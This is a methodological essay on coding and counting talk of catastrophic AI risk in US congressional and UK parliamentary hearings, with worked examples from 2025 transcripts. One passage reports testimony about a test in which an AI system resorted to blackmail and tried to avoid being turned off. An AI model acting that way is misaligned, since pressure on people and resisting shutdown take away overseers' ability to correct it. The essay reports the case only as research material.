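# Catastrophic risk in US congressional and UK parliamentary AI hearings since 2023: what content analysis shows

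## What do AI hearings record, and which of them should be counted?

Since 2023, committees of the United States Congress and the United Kingdom Parliament have questioned hundreds of witnesses about artificial intelligence (AI). Some witnesses and legislators have talked about catastrophes such as human extinction, AI systems that people can no longer stop, biological weapons built with a chatbot's help, and cyberattacks that could cripple a country. The same sessions also cover more familiar subjects such as jobs, discrimination and competition with China. Many people who follow AI policy believe that talk of catastrophe peaked in 2023 and has faded since. Testing that belief requires counting how often catastrophe comes up, and the count depends a good deal on which sessions the researcher includes and which record of them the researcher reads.

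The usual method is content analysis, in which a researcher writes rules for sorting passages of text into categories, sorts the passages, and counts how many fall into each. The rules are called the codebook, and the people or language models that apply them are called coders. Researchers report results as a count (the number of passages in a category) or a share (that number divided by all the passages the coders sorted).

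The useful comparison for AI hearings covers eight subjects, four of them catastrophic. Extinction means the death of everyone or nearly everyone. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Biological weapons covers AI that helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, and cyber catastrophe covers AI-aided attacks that do mass harm, not everyday scams. The other four subjects are jobs, bias (AI that treats some groups worse than others), China (as a rival or a threat) and innovation (the benefits of AI and the downsides of hindering it).

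*Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), a House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform transcript from September of that year, shows that these subjects overlap in practice. Shontel Brown, the senior Democrat present, said that Black workers are disproportionately concentrated in the jobs most at risk of automation, a remark about both jobs and bias. Kinsey Fabrizio, who heads a trade association for technology companies, discussed China's state investment in AI and then asked for a ten-year pause on enforcing state and local AI laws. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a think tank, described AI systems that rapidly help to build their own successors, and later said that the problem of giving AI reliable values is unsolved. Whether Hammond's remarks count as concern about loss of control depends on how the codebook defines that category.

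### How a congressional hearing runs

A hearing is a formal public session in which a congressional committee questions witnesses it has invited. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains how committees arrange witnesses in its guide *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committee aides identify candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter of invitation. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may choose to hear only particular ones, and they may invite a celebrity to attract the press. Counts of what witnesses say therefore partly reflect whom the committee wanted to hear.

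The majority party controls the schedule and most of the invitations. House rules entitle the minority to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of the minority members ask. This "minority witness rule" dates from a 1970 law. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes it as a backstop that members rarely invoke, and reports that the majority usually invites the minority's choice after some negotiation. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations. The September 2025 hearing had three witnesses, and the transcript labels one, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, as the minority witness.

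When panels are made up this way, a change of party control can alter what witnesses talk about even if nobody in Congress has changed their mind. There is some evidence that this happens. Irani, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates*, measured how closely legislators' arguments resembled those of the witnesses at their hearings. In hearings on abortion, Republicans' arguments were closer to the witnesses' when their party held the majority. They found no such pattern in hearings on genetically modified organisms, and AI hearings could resemble either case.

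Each witness supplies written testimony, which is usually much longer than what the witness reads aloud. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) gives the Senate deadline for submitting it as at least one day before the witness appears, though a committee's leaders can waive this. House committees must post written testimony online no later than one day after the witness appears, according to Hudiburg's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

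A congressional hearing opens with statements from the chair and usually the ranking member (the most senior member of the minority). The witnesses then summarise their testimony, often in five minutes each, and the members take turns to ask questions. The parties normally alternate, and the chair calls members either by seniority or by order of arrival (the "early bird rule"). In the House, each member gets five minutes, but committees can vote for longer questioning periods of up to an hour, split equally between the parties. Senate rules set no time limit, but several Senate committees have adopted their own. Staff often draft the questions that senators ask.

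This timetable affects the data. A speaking turn, meaning everything one person says before another person speaks, may be a five-minute opening statement or a two-word reply. Counting turns gives a quick exchange about chips in Taiwan far more weight than a single long warning in a witness's opening remarks, while counting words does the reverse. Members also leave many questions unasked because the rounds are short. The September 2025 session lasted 78 minutes from the call to order to adjournment.

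Members can make up some of the loss with questions for the record, which they send to witnesses after the hearing for written reply. Research!America's *QFR Backgrounder* (2026), an explainer from a research advocacy group, notes that the replies formally enter the hearing record. However, they can be hard to obtain. Brown submitted questions for Turner Lee after the September 2025 hearing, and the transcript lists them only as documents that "may be available upon request".

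### Select committees and debates at Westminster

The British counterpart of a hearing is the oral evidence session, which a select committee holds as part of an inquiry. An inquiry takes oral and written evidence on one topic and usually leads to a published report, according to the UK Parliament's *Inquiry*, an index of committee work. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) is the transcript of a session with three ministers on 8 July 2026, the final panel of an inquiry that opened in March. It contains questions 195 to 237, because the numbering continues from one session to the next. These numbered questions give researchers a ready-made unit for counting that congressional transcripts lack.

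Members of the two legislatures are also supposed to behave differently. According to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure, MPs should use questions to draw evidence out of witnesses and save their own views for the report at the end. A member of Congress who worries about extinction can say so for five minutes in an opening statement, while an MP with the same worry should, in principle, reveal it only through the choice of questions. Comparing how often American and British members voice concern would therefore partly measure this difference in norms.

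UK committees publish written evidence alongside the transcripts, as the House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written or oral evidence* explains, but much of it comes from people and organisations who never give oral evidence. It has no exact American equivalent and should be counted separately from the written testimony of invited witnesses.

Unlike an oral evidence session, a debate in either House has no witnesses. Members address one another or question ministers, and Hansard, the official report, covers what they say. On 26 January 2026, for example, the House of Lords took an oral question on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed people at intellectual work. The exchange appears in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The same afternoon, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI) held an "evidence meeting" on the next wave of AI in a Lords committee room. Members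 set up such groups informally around a shared interest, and the groups have none of a select committee's powers. APPG AI's published account of the meeting, *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), contains only the parts of the discussion that its editors judged crucial. Neither event was an oral evidence session, but a search of parliamentary material for "superintelligence" or "evidence" might well return both.

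### Choosing hearings by title or by keyword

The quickest way to find AI hearings is to look at their titles. An online tracker called *Hearings* does roughly this for Congress, listing meetings with AI in the title or committee name. In May 2026 it listed 40 meetings, the oldest from March 2025. Seven took place in two subcommittees with "artificial intelligence" in their names, but their listed titles do not mention AI. One concerned packing the Supreme Court and another the American stone slab industry. Four more were business meetings, where members work on bills and no witness testifies, and the first bill on one of those agendas would make daylight saving time permanent.

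Ignoring committee names excludes the hearing on stone slabs, but titles still depend on how chairs choose to divide and label a subject. Six of the 40 entries belong to a single series, "Building an AI-Ready America", which the House Education and Workforce Committee and its subcommittees held between January and April 2026 on work, training and teaching. A researcher who gave every hearing equal weight would find a surge of interest in jobs in early 2026, partly because one committee split one subject into six hearings. Selection by title also misses discussion of AI in hearings about something else. For example, if a senator asked about AI-designed pathogens at a health agency's budget hearing, the title would not show it. The tracker's makers also say their coverage is partial because not every committee's schedule reaches the congressional data feed they use.

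Searching for keywords in what people said at hearings finds the budget hearing, but it also finds a great many hearings in which AI came up only briefly. Irani and colleagues dealt with that problem in three steps when they collected hearings on abortion and GMOs from the 109th to the 117th Congress (2005 to the start of 2023). They began with a seed word for each issue and kept every hearing that contained it at least three times. They then used software to find other words that commonly went with the issue, and kept hearings in which the expanded set of keywords appeared more than ten times in total. Finally, they gave GPT-4, a language model, the first 3,000 words spoken at each remaining hearing and asked whether the hearing was primarily about the issue. That left 26 hearings on abortion, with 7,363 statements, and 14 on GMOs, with 2,810.

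The seed-word test would include far too many hearings if applied to AI. An average congressional transcript runs to more than 33,000 words, and since 2023 three mentions of AI in a text of that length can mean very little. The name of a subcommittee can also produce false matches. In the September 2025 transcript, it appears on the title page, above the list of members and at the head of the proceedings before anyone speaks. A hearing held by a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name could therefore pass the test even if its subject were court packing. Removing the front matter before searching solves this. The test would wrongly exclude fewer hearings, mainly those where people said "algorithms", "chatbots" or "autonomous systems" and rarely used the seed term.

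The enlarged keyword set is riskier for AI than it was for abortion. Words that often appear alongside AI include "data", "chips", "innovation" and "technology", and hearings on electricity prices or online privacy will use such words more than ten times and so pass the threshold. Yet the threshold would exclude the imagined budget hearing, in which one senator spent five minutes on pathogens and said "AI" six times. Long hearings also pass a fixed threshold more easily than short ones. If the extra words include "extinction" or "bioweapon", the search will favour hearings where people discussed catastrophe, and the measured share of catastrophic talk will be too high. The search terms should therefore describe the technology and not any of the eight subjects.

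The language-model check would remove most of the irrelevant hearings, since a model can tell a hearing about AI from one about the power grid. But the model reads only the first 3,000 words. In the September 2025 hearing, those would end at about the third witness's opening statement, before any member had asked a question. The check would reject a hearing where AI comes up only in the questions. It also requires a hearing to be "primarily about" AI, so it might reject a biosecurity hearing that spent half its time on AI.

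The sensible way to measure how often catastrophe comes up is to draw two samples and analyze them separately. One is a core set of hearings whose titles show they were plainly about AI, and the other is a wider set of passages about AI from anywhere in Congress, found by keyword. A trend that appears in both is probably real, while one that appears only in the core set may come from how chairs named their hearings.

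### Two collections of transcripts

Researchers can build on two large existing collections of congressional hearings. Both draw on GovInfo, the US Government Publishing Office's free website, but they end too early to cover the whole period since 2023.

*CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 32,697 hearings held by 86 committees between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts for 32,435 of them. The unit is the whole hearing, stored as one text with details such as the date, committee and witnesses. GovInfo's records contained typing errors, listed the same committee under different names and did not reliably identify subcommittees, so the team standardised the committee names and identified the subcommittee for 17,507 hearings. This makes it easier to follow one committee over time. The dataset is severely limited for studying AI, however. When the team looked closely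 at the House Energy and Commerce Committee, they found no transcripts for 2021 and 2022 and only a few for 2023, the year in which concern about catastrophe supposedly peaked.

*C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) divides hearings into much smaller units. It splits 16,130 hearings from the 108th to the 117th Congress into 3,319,386 speaking turns ("utterances"), then identifies the questions and answers and pairs them. The dataset covers 76 committees, 1,774 committee members and 69,149 witnesses. Researchers can use it to separate what members ask from what witnesses volunteer, which would take more work with whole transcripts. But the team collected its transcripts in April 2022, so the dataset contains none of the AI hearings held since 2023.

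The same method can be applied to newer hearings, but its error rates carry over too. Rudra and colleagues checked 500 turns from each Congress by hand and found that about 94 percent were split correctly. Errors ranged from 4 in 500 for the 112th Congress to 77 in 500 for the 117th, the most recent one checked. Most occurred because the software merged separate utterances, which is a problem for a study of catastrophic risk because a merged turn can attribute a witness's warning to a senator. The method told questions from answers correctly 87 percent of the time, but it did worse on questions, identifying 291 of 379. Formatting varies between committees and over time, so anyone who applies the method to hearings from 2025 or 2026 should repeat the hand check on those hearings.

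### Late, uncorrected and unofficial transcripts

Official transcripts of US hearings often take months to appear. GovInfo's help page, *Congressional Hearings* (2024), gives a delay of two months to two years for most hearings and notes that some committees never release theirs on the site. *Committee Hearings*, a guide from ProQuest, a commercial publisher of congressional records, puts the usual wait at six months to a year. Some transcripts appear sooner. The one for the September 2025 hearing has a 2025 imprint, so it took at most 15 weeks.

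The publication delay makes a simple count unreliable for 2026. In early December, transcripts of October and November hearings have barely had time to appear, and some from January may not be published until 2028. Suppose, for illustration, that committees held 40 AI hearings in 2025 and another 40 in 2026, and that at the end of 2026 GovInfo had 32 transcripts from 2025 and 12 from 2026. A researcher counting mentions of extinction would see a fall of more than 60 percent even if people brought it up just as often. The share of published hearings that mention extinction is more reliable, because missing hearings are left out of both the numerator and the denominator. It is still misleading if the committees that publish late are also the ones where catastrophe comes up most, and a committee that handles sensitive security matters may well publish late.

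Some sources are available sooner. House written statements are online within a day of the hearing. The Senate has 21 business days to post a transcript or recording of a public meeting, and need only keep it posted until the end of the Congress after the meeting, so it is wise to save a copy. Press, commercial and machine-made transcripts can appear within hours or days. *Congressional Witnesses*, from the unofficial Congressional Hearing Database, lists 3,569 witnesses from machine-made transcripts that software has divided by speaker. All three kinds of transcript generally leave out written testimony, and no one who attended the hearing has checked them. Misheard technical terms matter more than usual in an analysis that searches for particular words.

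British transcripts come out within days. The UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026) gives 13 July 2026 as the publication date for the ministers' session of 8 July. Many transcripts are uncorrected at first, including that of the 29 October 2025 session in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The committee attaches a notice to such transcripts stating that neither members nor witnesses have had a chance to correct the record, and giving them 14 days to send in changes. The lack of correction matters little for counting subjects, but a quotation whose meaning depends on a single word, such as "could" or "will", is worth checking against the corrected version or the video.

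Official transcripts also vary in what they include. House rules call for a "substantially verbatim" account of what people said, but practice varies on what else is published with it. Nancy Mace, who chaired the September 2025 hearing, told the witnesses that their written statements would appear in full in the record. The published transcript contains only the oral statements and refers readers to a separate House website for the rest. By contrast, an official U.S. House transcript from the 117th Congress includes written statements and the answers to questions sent after the hearing. In that transcript, the oral statement of one witness, Philip Joyce, takes up about three pages and his written statement takes up ten. Comparing word counts from two such documents would make the older hearing appear to contain much more discussion of every topic, including catastrophic risk. The safest approach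 is to apply one counting rule to every year, such as counting only spoken words and tallying written testimony separately, even where a fuller text is available for some years.

### Closed doors and borderline events

Some of the most important conversations about AI left no public transcript. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, closed three AI briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" to the public, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The forums took place in 2023, so the public record is thinnest for the year that people remember as the peak. Researchers can't code what was said in these closed sessions, so a low count in public hearings for 2023 would not prove that senators heard little about extinction that year.

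Public transcripts also omit closed committee hearings. Hudiburg lists danger to national security among the grounds on which a House committee may vote to close a hearing. Most committees can vote to close one further day of hearings, while Appropriations, Armed Services, Homeland Security and Intelligence can close up to five. Closed sessions are more likely to cover biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure than bias or retraining, so public transcripts probably understate attention to biological and cyber risks relative to other subjects. Outsiders cannot estimate by how much. Private briefings by AI companies and conversations between committee staff and witnesses are missing too.

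Between the formal hearing and the closed room lie field hearings, seminars, video conferences and roundtables, all of which committees use to gather information. A workable rule is to count an event if it meets four conditions:

- a committee or subcommittee convened it as a hearing or an oral evidence session under its own rules;
- the public could attend or watch;
- at least one invited witness answered members' questions;
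- a full transcript or recording exists.

Under this rule, a field hearing in a factory counts, and so does a formal hearing that the chair runs as an informal conversation. Business meetings, chamber debates and the all-party group's evidence meeting do not count. Public roundtables held outside the formal procedure, such as the House roundtable of April 2026, go on a separate list with their dates and organisers. Readers can then see whether adding them would change the trend, and the researcher cannot add them unannounced to a year with too little material. Closed events, such as the nine Insight Forums, go on their own list and are marked as missing, because a zero would mean that nobody mentioned catastrophe at them.

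## How is a statement coded as concern about catastrophe?

After choosing the hearings, the researcher has to decide which passages count as concern about catastrophe, and reasonable people will disagree about many of them. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a hearing held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025, records the Republican congressman Dusty Johnson telling the witnesses that what he has heard has probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". This sounds like concern about catastrophe, but Johnson names no catastrophe and goes on to ask about the location of data centres.

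A codebook sets rules for classifying statements in advance, so that coders do not rely on their mood or on what they hope to find. It must specify how much text receives a single code, whether that text can belong to several categories, and how to code statements that mention a danger only to dismiss it.

### Words, statements, turns and hearings

The smallest unit of coding is the word. A program searches the transcripts for words such as "extinction" or "bioweapon" and counts the matches. This takes little work and gives the same answer every time, but a match shows only that someone used the word.

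Sentences carry more meaning than single words. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) uses a language model to assign each sentence in parliamentary speeches on AI the frame (the angle on the issue) that fits best, or two frames if one is not enough. This approach often fails on spoken argument, where the meaning of a sentence can depend on what came before it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat at the June 2025 hearing, described machines escaping human control and then said, "We cannot let this happen." Read alone, that sentence does not show what "this" refers to.

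A statement is a run of sentences that makes one point. Leach (2026) coded six Senate hearings this way in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, marking passages of one to six lines, most about three. With this method, two coders can disagree about where a statement starts and stops as well as what it is about.

Speaking turns are easier to separate, since the transcript names each new speaker. But Krishnamoorthi's opening statement appears under seven speaker labels, because the court reporter repeated his name after every poster and video. A program that relied on the labels would count seven turns instead of one. The statement fills 80 lines, and only about 25 of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If the turn is the unit of analysis, all 80 lines count as a warning about AGI.

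The largest unit of coding is the whole document. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied 18 reports by AI committees in US states. For one part of the analysis, they recorded only whether a report mentioned a given risk, although the reports ran from 5 to 100 pages and the long ones had much more room to mention it. When they compared the benefits and risks of AI in different sectors, they also scored depth, giving zero if the topic was absent, one for a passing mention, and two for a substantive discussion, such as a section of its own or several examples.

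Coding small units and adding them up later is safest. If coders mark individual statements and record the speaking turn, speaker and hearing each belongs to, anyone can later count how many turns or hearings mention biological weapons. If they code only whole hearings, nobody can tell which sentence led to a "yes". When time is short, coding by turn is a reasonable compromise, as long as coders split long opening statements into paragraphs.

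### Several codes for one passage

Some codebooks require coders to assign each passage one main subject, so the shares add up to 100 percent and the arithmetic stays simple. But this works badly for hearings where members raise catastrophe while discussing something else. The June 2025 hearing was about competition with China. If coders had to choose one subject, they would put Krishnamoorthi's opening statement under China, and the data would not include his warning about machines.

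Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, faced the same choice when they built a tool that scores AI policies on five themes, including safety and national security. Some of the 24 experts they interviewed wanted less overlap between the themes, while others found the overlap informative. The team let a policy score on several themes at once. That is the better choice for hearings too, because a warning about Chinese AI designing a virus belongs to two categories.

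Coders can assign too many codes, though. In *AraCrypto-ML*, Bessghaier, Rouine and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 10,000 Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose, such as promoting or warning. In a sample of 1,000 posts that people also labelled, the model gave two or more labels to 39.8 percent of posts, compared with 29.6 percent in the final human version. One remedy is to have the coder, human or machine, copy out the words that justify each code.

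### Dismissals, quotations and the word "existential"

A workable test for concern, as opposed to mere mention, is whether the speaker treats the catastrophe as a real possibility worth acting on. The speaker must also state the danger explicitly. Migineishvili and colleagues counted "there is a risk that individual data is leaked" as a risk, but not "data privacy is important". By the same logic, a witness who says only that Congress must "get safety right" has not expressed concern about any particular catastrophe.

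Coders should record statements that dismiss the risk but not count them as concern. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, told the June 2025 hearing that too much of the conversation about AI dwelt on "all the bad things that could happen". Many such remarks in a hearing show that people are arguing about the danger, but not that they are worried about it.

Answers that both dismiss and raise concerns are harder to code. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether a test in which an AI system resorted to blackmail should worry him. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told him no, because companies study and publish such behaviour. In the same answer, Clark said that severe risks could come from Chinese models. One simple rule is to count a turn if any part of it treats the danger as real. The researcher should report that this rule raises the total slightly.

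A quotation should count as the speaker's own concern if the speaker endorses it or builds on it. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works at an AI policy group, cited Nobel laureates who fear that people may lose control of very advanced AI, then asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure that risk, so the concern is his as well as theirs. A quotation should not count if the witness is only listing what other people fear or disagrees with it.

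Accurate coding depends on crediting each statement to the right speaker. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, measured whose voices appear in news coverage of AI, both by hand and with software. Political actors made up 3.2 percent of the voices in the hand count and 32.8 percent in the automated one. The software looked for people and bodies named as the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were speaking. Speaker labels prevent most such mistakes in hearings, but not all. In the June transcript, a reply of "Yes, sir" to a question from Johnson is labeled "Mr. Johnson", but it almost certainly came from Beall, whom Johnson was questioning.

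A question should also count as concern when it presents the danger as something that could really happen. If only assertions counted, a member who asked whether China might lose control of its own AI would drop out of the data. The data would miss more concern at Westminster, where MPs are meant to save their views for their committee's report.

"Existential" is the hardest word to code. In discussions of catastrophic risk it usually refers to the survival of humanity, but a publisher may call AI an existential threat to local newspapers, an illustrator may say the same about a profession, and a senator may use the word for China's threat to the United States. One of the six hearings that Leach studied was about the future of journalism and had two media trade associations on the panel, so a search for "existential" there could easily return warnings about newsrooms. The coder should ask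 what would cease to exist. If it is a firm, an occupation or a nation, the passage is not about human extinction. If the speaker never says, the coder should ignore the word and rely on the rest of the passage.

A short codebook for the eight subjects could read as follows.

| Category | Include | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could kill everyone or nearly everyone | "Existential" threats to a firm, a job or a nation, or to nothing in particular |
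| Loss of control | People may be unable to correct, stop or switch off an AI system | Ordinary errors, or a government "losing control" of a market or its chips |
| Biological weapons | AI could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen | AI in medicine or biology with no mention of such harm |
| Cyber catastrophe | An AI-aided attack could do mass harm, for example by destroying power grids | Scams, data theft, or a cyberattack of unstated scale |
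| Jobs | AI's effect on employment, pay or the skills workers need | A speaker's own career, or "doing a good job" |
| Bias | AI treats some groups of people worse than others | "Bias" as a technical fault or political slant, with no group affected |
| China | China is a rival or threat in AI, including plain references to a race with it | China only as a place, such as a researcher's birthplace |
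| Innovation | A stated benefit of AI, or a warning against holding it back | "Innovation" or "promise" in passing, with no benefit named |

For the first four, the speaker must also pass the test for concern. The two rules on biological and cyber threats exclude only the cases that are most clearly not catastrophic. Where such threats become catastrophic is a question for later.

Any list of categories limits what coders can find. Leach studied how the technology industry shapes legislators' thinking, and sorted the Senate testimony into claims that AI is hugely beneficial, that it is inevitable, and that it serves American values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told one of those hearings that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". Leach cites the remark when discussing inevitability. Under the codebook above, it would go uncoded because the phrase does not specify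 the harm. Keeping a separate list of such general warnings may help researchers check whether people have started hinting at catastrophe instead of naming it.

### Ten turns from the China committee

The June 2025 hearing is a good place to try the rules because its 100 minutes contain nearly everything that makes coding difficult. The ten turns below illustrate how the rules apply. They are interesting cases hand-picked from a transcript with about 160 speaker labels, so the proportion that mention catastrophe is not an estimate for the whole hearing.

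The third column shows whether a keyword search would have found the turn. The search terms are "extinction", "existential", "superintelligence", "lose control", "loss of control", "biological weapon", "bioweapon" and "cyberattack".

| Turn | Codes | Keyword match? | Catastrophic concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi's opening statement, with a clip from *The Matrix* | Loss of control, bias, China, innovation | No | Yes |
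| Beall's opening statement | Loss of control, biological weapons, cyber catastrophe, China, innovation | Yes | Yes |
| Clark's opening statement | Loss of control, biological weapons, China, innovation | Yes | Yes |
| Mahnken's answer on a ban on state AI laws | Innovation | No | No |
| Dunn's question about the blackmail test | Loss of control | No | Yes |
| Johnson's reaction to the testimony | China | No | No |
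| Torres on the race to superintelligence | China | Yes | No |
| Brown on workers left behind | Jobs, China | No | No |
| Tokuda's question on loss of control | Loss of control, China | Yes | Yes |
| Moran's question on automated AI research | Loss of control, China | No | Yes |

Krishnamoorthi played a film clip that he introduced as coming from *The Matrix*. The transcript records it only as "Video shown", so the coder has to rely on his description of the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control. He called this a nightmare scenario that should wake Congress up, and said he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. That is clear concern about loss of control, but it is not coded as extinction, because "the last of humankind" describes the film and he never said that AI might kill everyone. The bias code comes from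 a passage about Chinese software that sets off a "Uyghur alarm" so that police can arrest members of that ethnic group.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced her topic as "a bit existential", then said Beall's testimony made clear that superintelligence is "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". The extinction code does not apply because neither phrase establishes whether the threat is to humanity or to the country. She then asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of its systems, and whether that could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with, so the loss-of-control code is easy to justify. She also mentioned that today's models "exhibit bias", but the bias code does not apply because she named no group that suffers from it.

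The turn by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is harder to code. He said that AI systems would soon do their own research and development and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control", then asked how the United States could best harness this while keeping it from China. A coder could reasonably say that Moran was worried about the competition rather than about AI. The table includes his turn because he described the lack of control as a real prospect and asked what to do. Dunn's turn is also debatable, since the harm he imagined was an AI misusing his banking data. It counts because he was reacting to a system that had been "attempting to avoid being turned off". A stricter coder who rejected both would find four turns of concern instead of six.

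A warning can change as it passes from one speaker to another, as Beall's did when Johnson repeated it. Beall had said people were growing numb to headlines about the AI race with China. Johnson recalled this as numbness to headlines about "all of the dangers of AI". Beall had also said the world might face a crisis if any nation, particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence. In Johnson's version, the crisis would come from losing the race. His alarm was plainly sincere, but China was the only one of the eight subjects that he raised.

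Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, talked about superintelligence without expressing any of Beall's worry. He described it as the prize in a strategic arms race and predicted that the first country to reach it would set the rules for everyone else. Shontel Brown raised jobs, as she did at the September 2025 hearing, and linked the subject to competition with China in her opening sentence.

### What each counting rule would report

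The keyword search matches four of the ten turns, correctly for Beall, Clark and Tokuda and wrongly for Torres. It misses Krishnamoorthi, Dunn and Moran, who all described loss of control in everyday language. "Extinction" does not occur in the transcript. Adding "AGI" would catch Krishnamoorthi, but it would also catch a later question in which Dunn asked what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world" and Mahnken replied about free markets and overregulation. If the search ignored capital letters and word boundaries, it would also match "imagine". Transcription errors add to the problem. "Threat" twice appears as "fret", and "chips" appears as "ships" when Beall discusses export controls.

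Six of the ten turns are coded for catastrophic concern and eight for China. Counting codes instead of turns reverses the order, since nine of the 23 codes are catastrophic and eight are about China. Catastrophe leads only because it has four categories and China has one. Beall's opening statement, for example, receives three catastrophe codes and one China code. To compare the two fairly, the researcher should first merge the four categories, then count the turns that contain any of them.

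A whole-hearing rule records only whether each topic came up at any point in the hearing. This hearing gets a tick for loss of control, biological weapons, cyber catastrophe, jobs, bias, China and innovation, but not for extinction. Bias gets the same tick as China, even though bias appears in one example in an opening statement and China comes up throughout. The depth scores that Migineishvili and colleagues used would give China a two and bias a one.

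Accounts from people who followed the hearing fit several of these results. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a Transformer newsletter article from that week, quoted Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Johnson at length and described a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. It also noted that the hearing focused on beating China. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi went through the whole video and judged that most of the talk was about winning the race, with some excellent questions about AGI. Striking excerpts are good evidence that members raised the subject, which was news in mid-2025, but poor evidence of how much of the hearing it took up. A reader who saw only the excerpts would probably overestimate that share.

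### How far two coders agree

If one person codes everything, readers can't tell whether the results reflect the hearings or that person's habits. The usual safeguard is to have two people code the same passages separately and compare. In Migineishvili and colleagues' study, one author applied the final codes to all 18 reports, and the findings then went to the others for agreement. This can catch blunders, but colleagues who see the findings first are less likely to reach different ones, and the procedure produces no measure of reliability.

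The simplest figure is the percentage of passages on which the coders agree. It is misleading for rare categories, because two coders who almost always say "no" will agree most of the time whatever they think. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance if each coder said "yes" just as often but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

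In an invented example, two coders read 200 turns and decide whether each expresses catastrophic concern. Both say yes to 18 turns and no to 170. On six turns only the first coder says yes, and on another six only the second does. They agree on 188 of 200 turns, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.94. Each coder said yes to 24 turns, or 12 percent. By chance they would both say yes 1.4 percent of the time (0.12 × 0.12) and both say no 77.4 percent of the time (0.88 × 0.88), so expected agreement (p_e) is about 0.789. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.72.

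The same 94 percent agreement on a subject that came up in half of all turns would give a kappa of 0.88. Kappa is lower in the invented case because most of the agreement is about turns where nothing catastrophic came up, such as a chair thanking a witness. Of the 30 turns that at least one coder flagged, both flagged only 18. If the second coder had marked every turn "no", the pair would still have agreed 88 percent of the time, with a kappa of zero.

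Kappa is unstable when a category is very rare, as extinction may well be. Suppose both coders say yes to the same three of the 200 turns, and each also flags one turn the other does not. Kappa is 0.74. If one coder changes one of the shared yeses to a no, it drops to 0.56. Bessghaier and colleagues, who had a category with only 16 examples in 1,000 posts, note this instability and also report a version of kappa that does not depend on how common the category is. Zai and colleagues used a related version for the same reason. In the earlier invented case, with 12 percent of turns flagged, that version would give 0.88 instead of 0.72. A study that reports "kappa" should therefore specify which version it used and include the number of turns in each cell so that readers can calculate the other.

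Zai and colleagues reached a good level of agreement, 0.70, on the frames in AI news coverage. That took eleven trained coders and three rounds of practice, and their frames were broader than the eight subjects here. The two people who labelled the cryptocurrency posts averaged 0.62 and disagreed about 399 of the 1,000 posts, which a third person resolved. Agreement will probably be similar in a first attempt at coding hearings for loss of control. Disagreements are useful at this stage because each cluster of them, such as those over turns like Moran's, points to a rule that needs rewriting.

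### False positives and rare categories

Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong, and a language model can repeat the same mistake across many passages. To measure how often this happens, researchers compare the coder's answers with trusted answers for a sample of passages, usually from careful human coders who discuss the hard cases. The comparison gives the coder's sensitivity, which is the proportion of passages expressing concern about catastrophe that it finds, and its specificity, which is the proportion of other passages that it correctly codes as not expressing that concern.

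A formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator uses these rates to correct the observed share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in a paper about language models that grade other models' work. In words:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a coder flags 12 percent of turns as catastrophic concern, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the formula gives a true share of 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9 percent. In a sample of 1,000 turns, about 93 would truly express concern, and the coder would find about 75 of them. The coder would also wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 907, or about 45. More than a third of the 120 flagged turns would be mistakes, because the 5 percent error rate applies to the much larger group of turns that don't express concern.

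Labelling errors have the opposite effect on common subjects. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a crossover point, below which these errors exaggerate how often a category occurs and above which they understate it. With the rates in the example, the crossover is at 20 percent. If China truly came up in 60 percent of turns and extinction in 1 percent, the coder would report 50 percent and about 6 percent. China would seem to come up about nine times as often as extinction, when it actually came up sixty times as often.

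The errors also flatten trends, which matters a lot for the claim that concern about catastrophe has faded. If the true share of turns expressing concern fell by half, from 4 percent to 2 percent, the uncorrected share would fall only from 8 percent to 6.5 percent, which a researcher might well call roughly stable.

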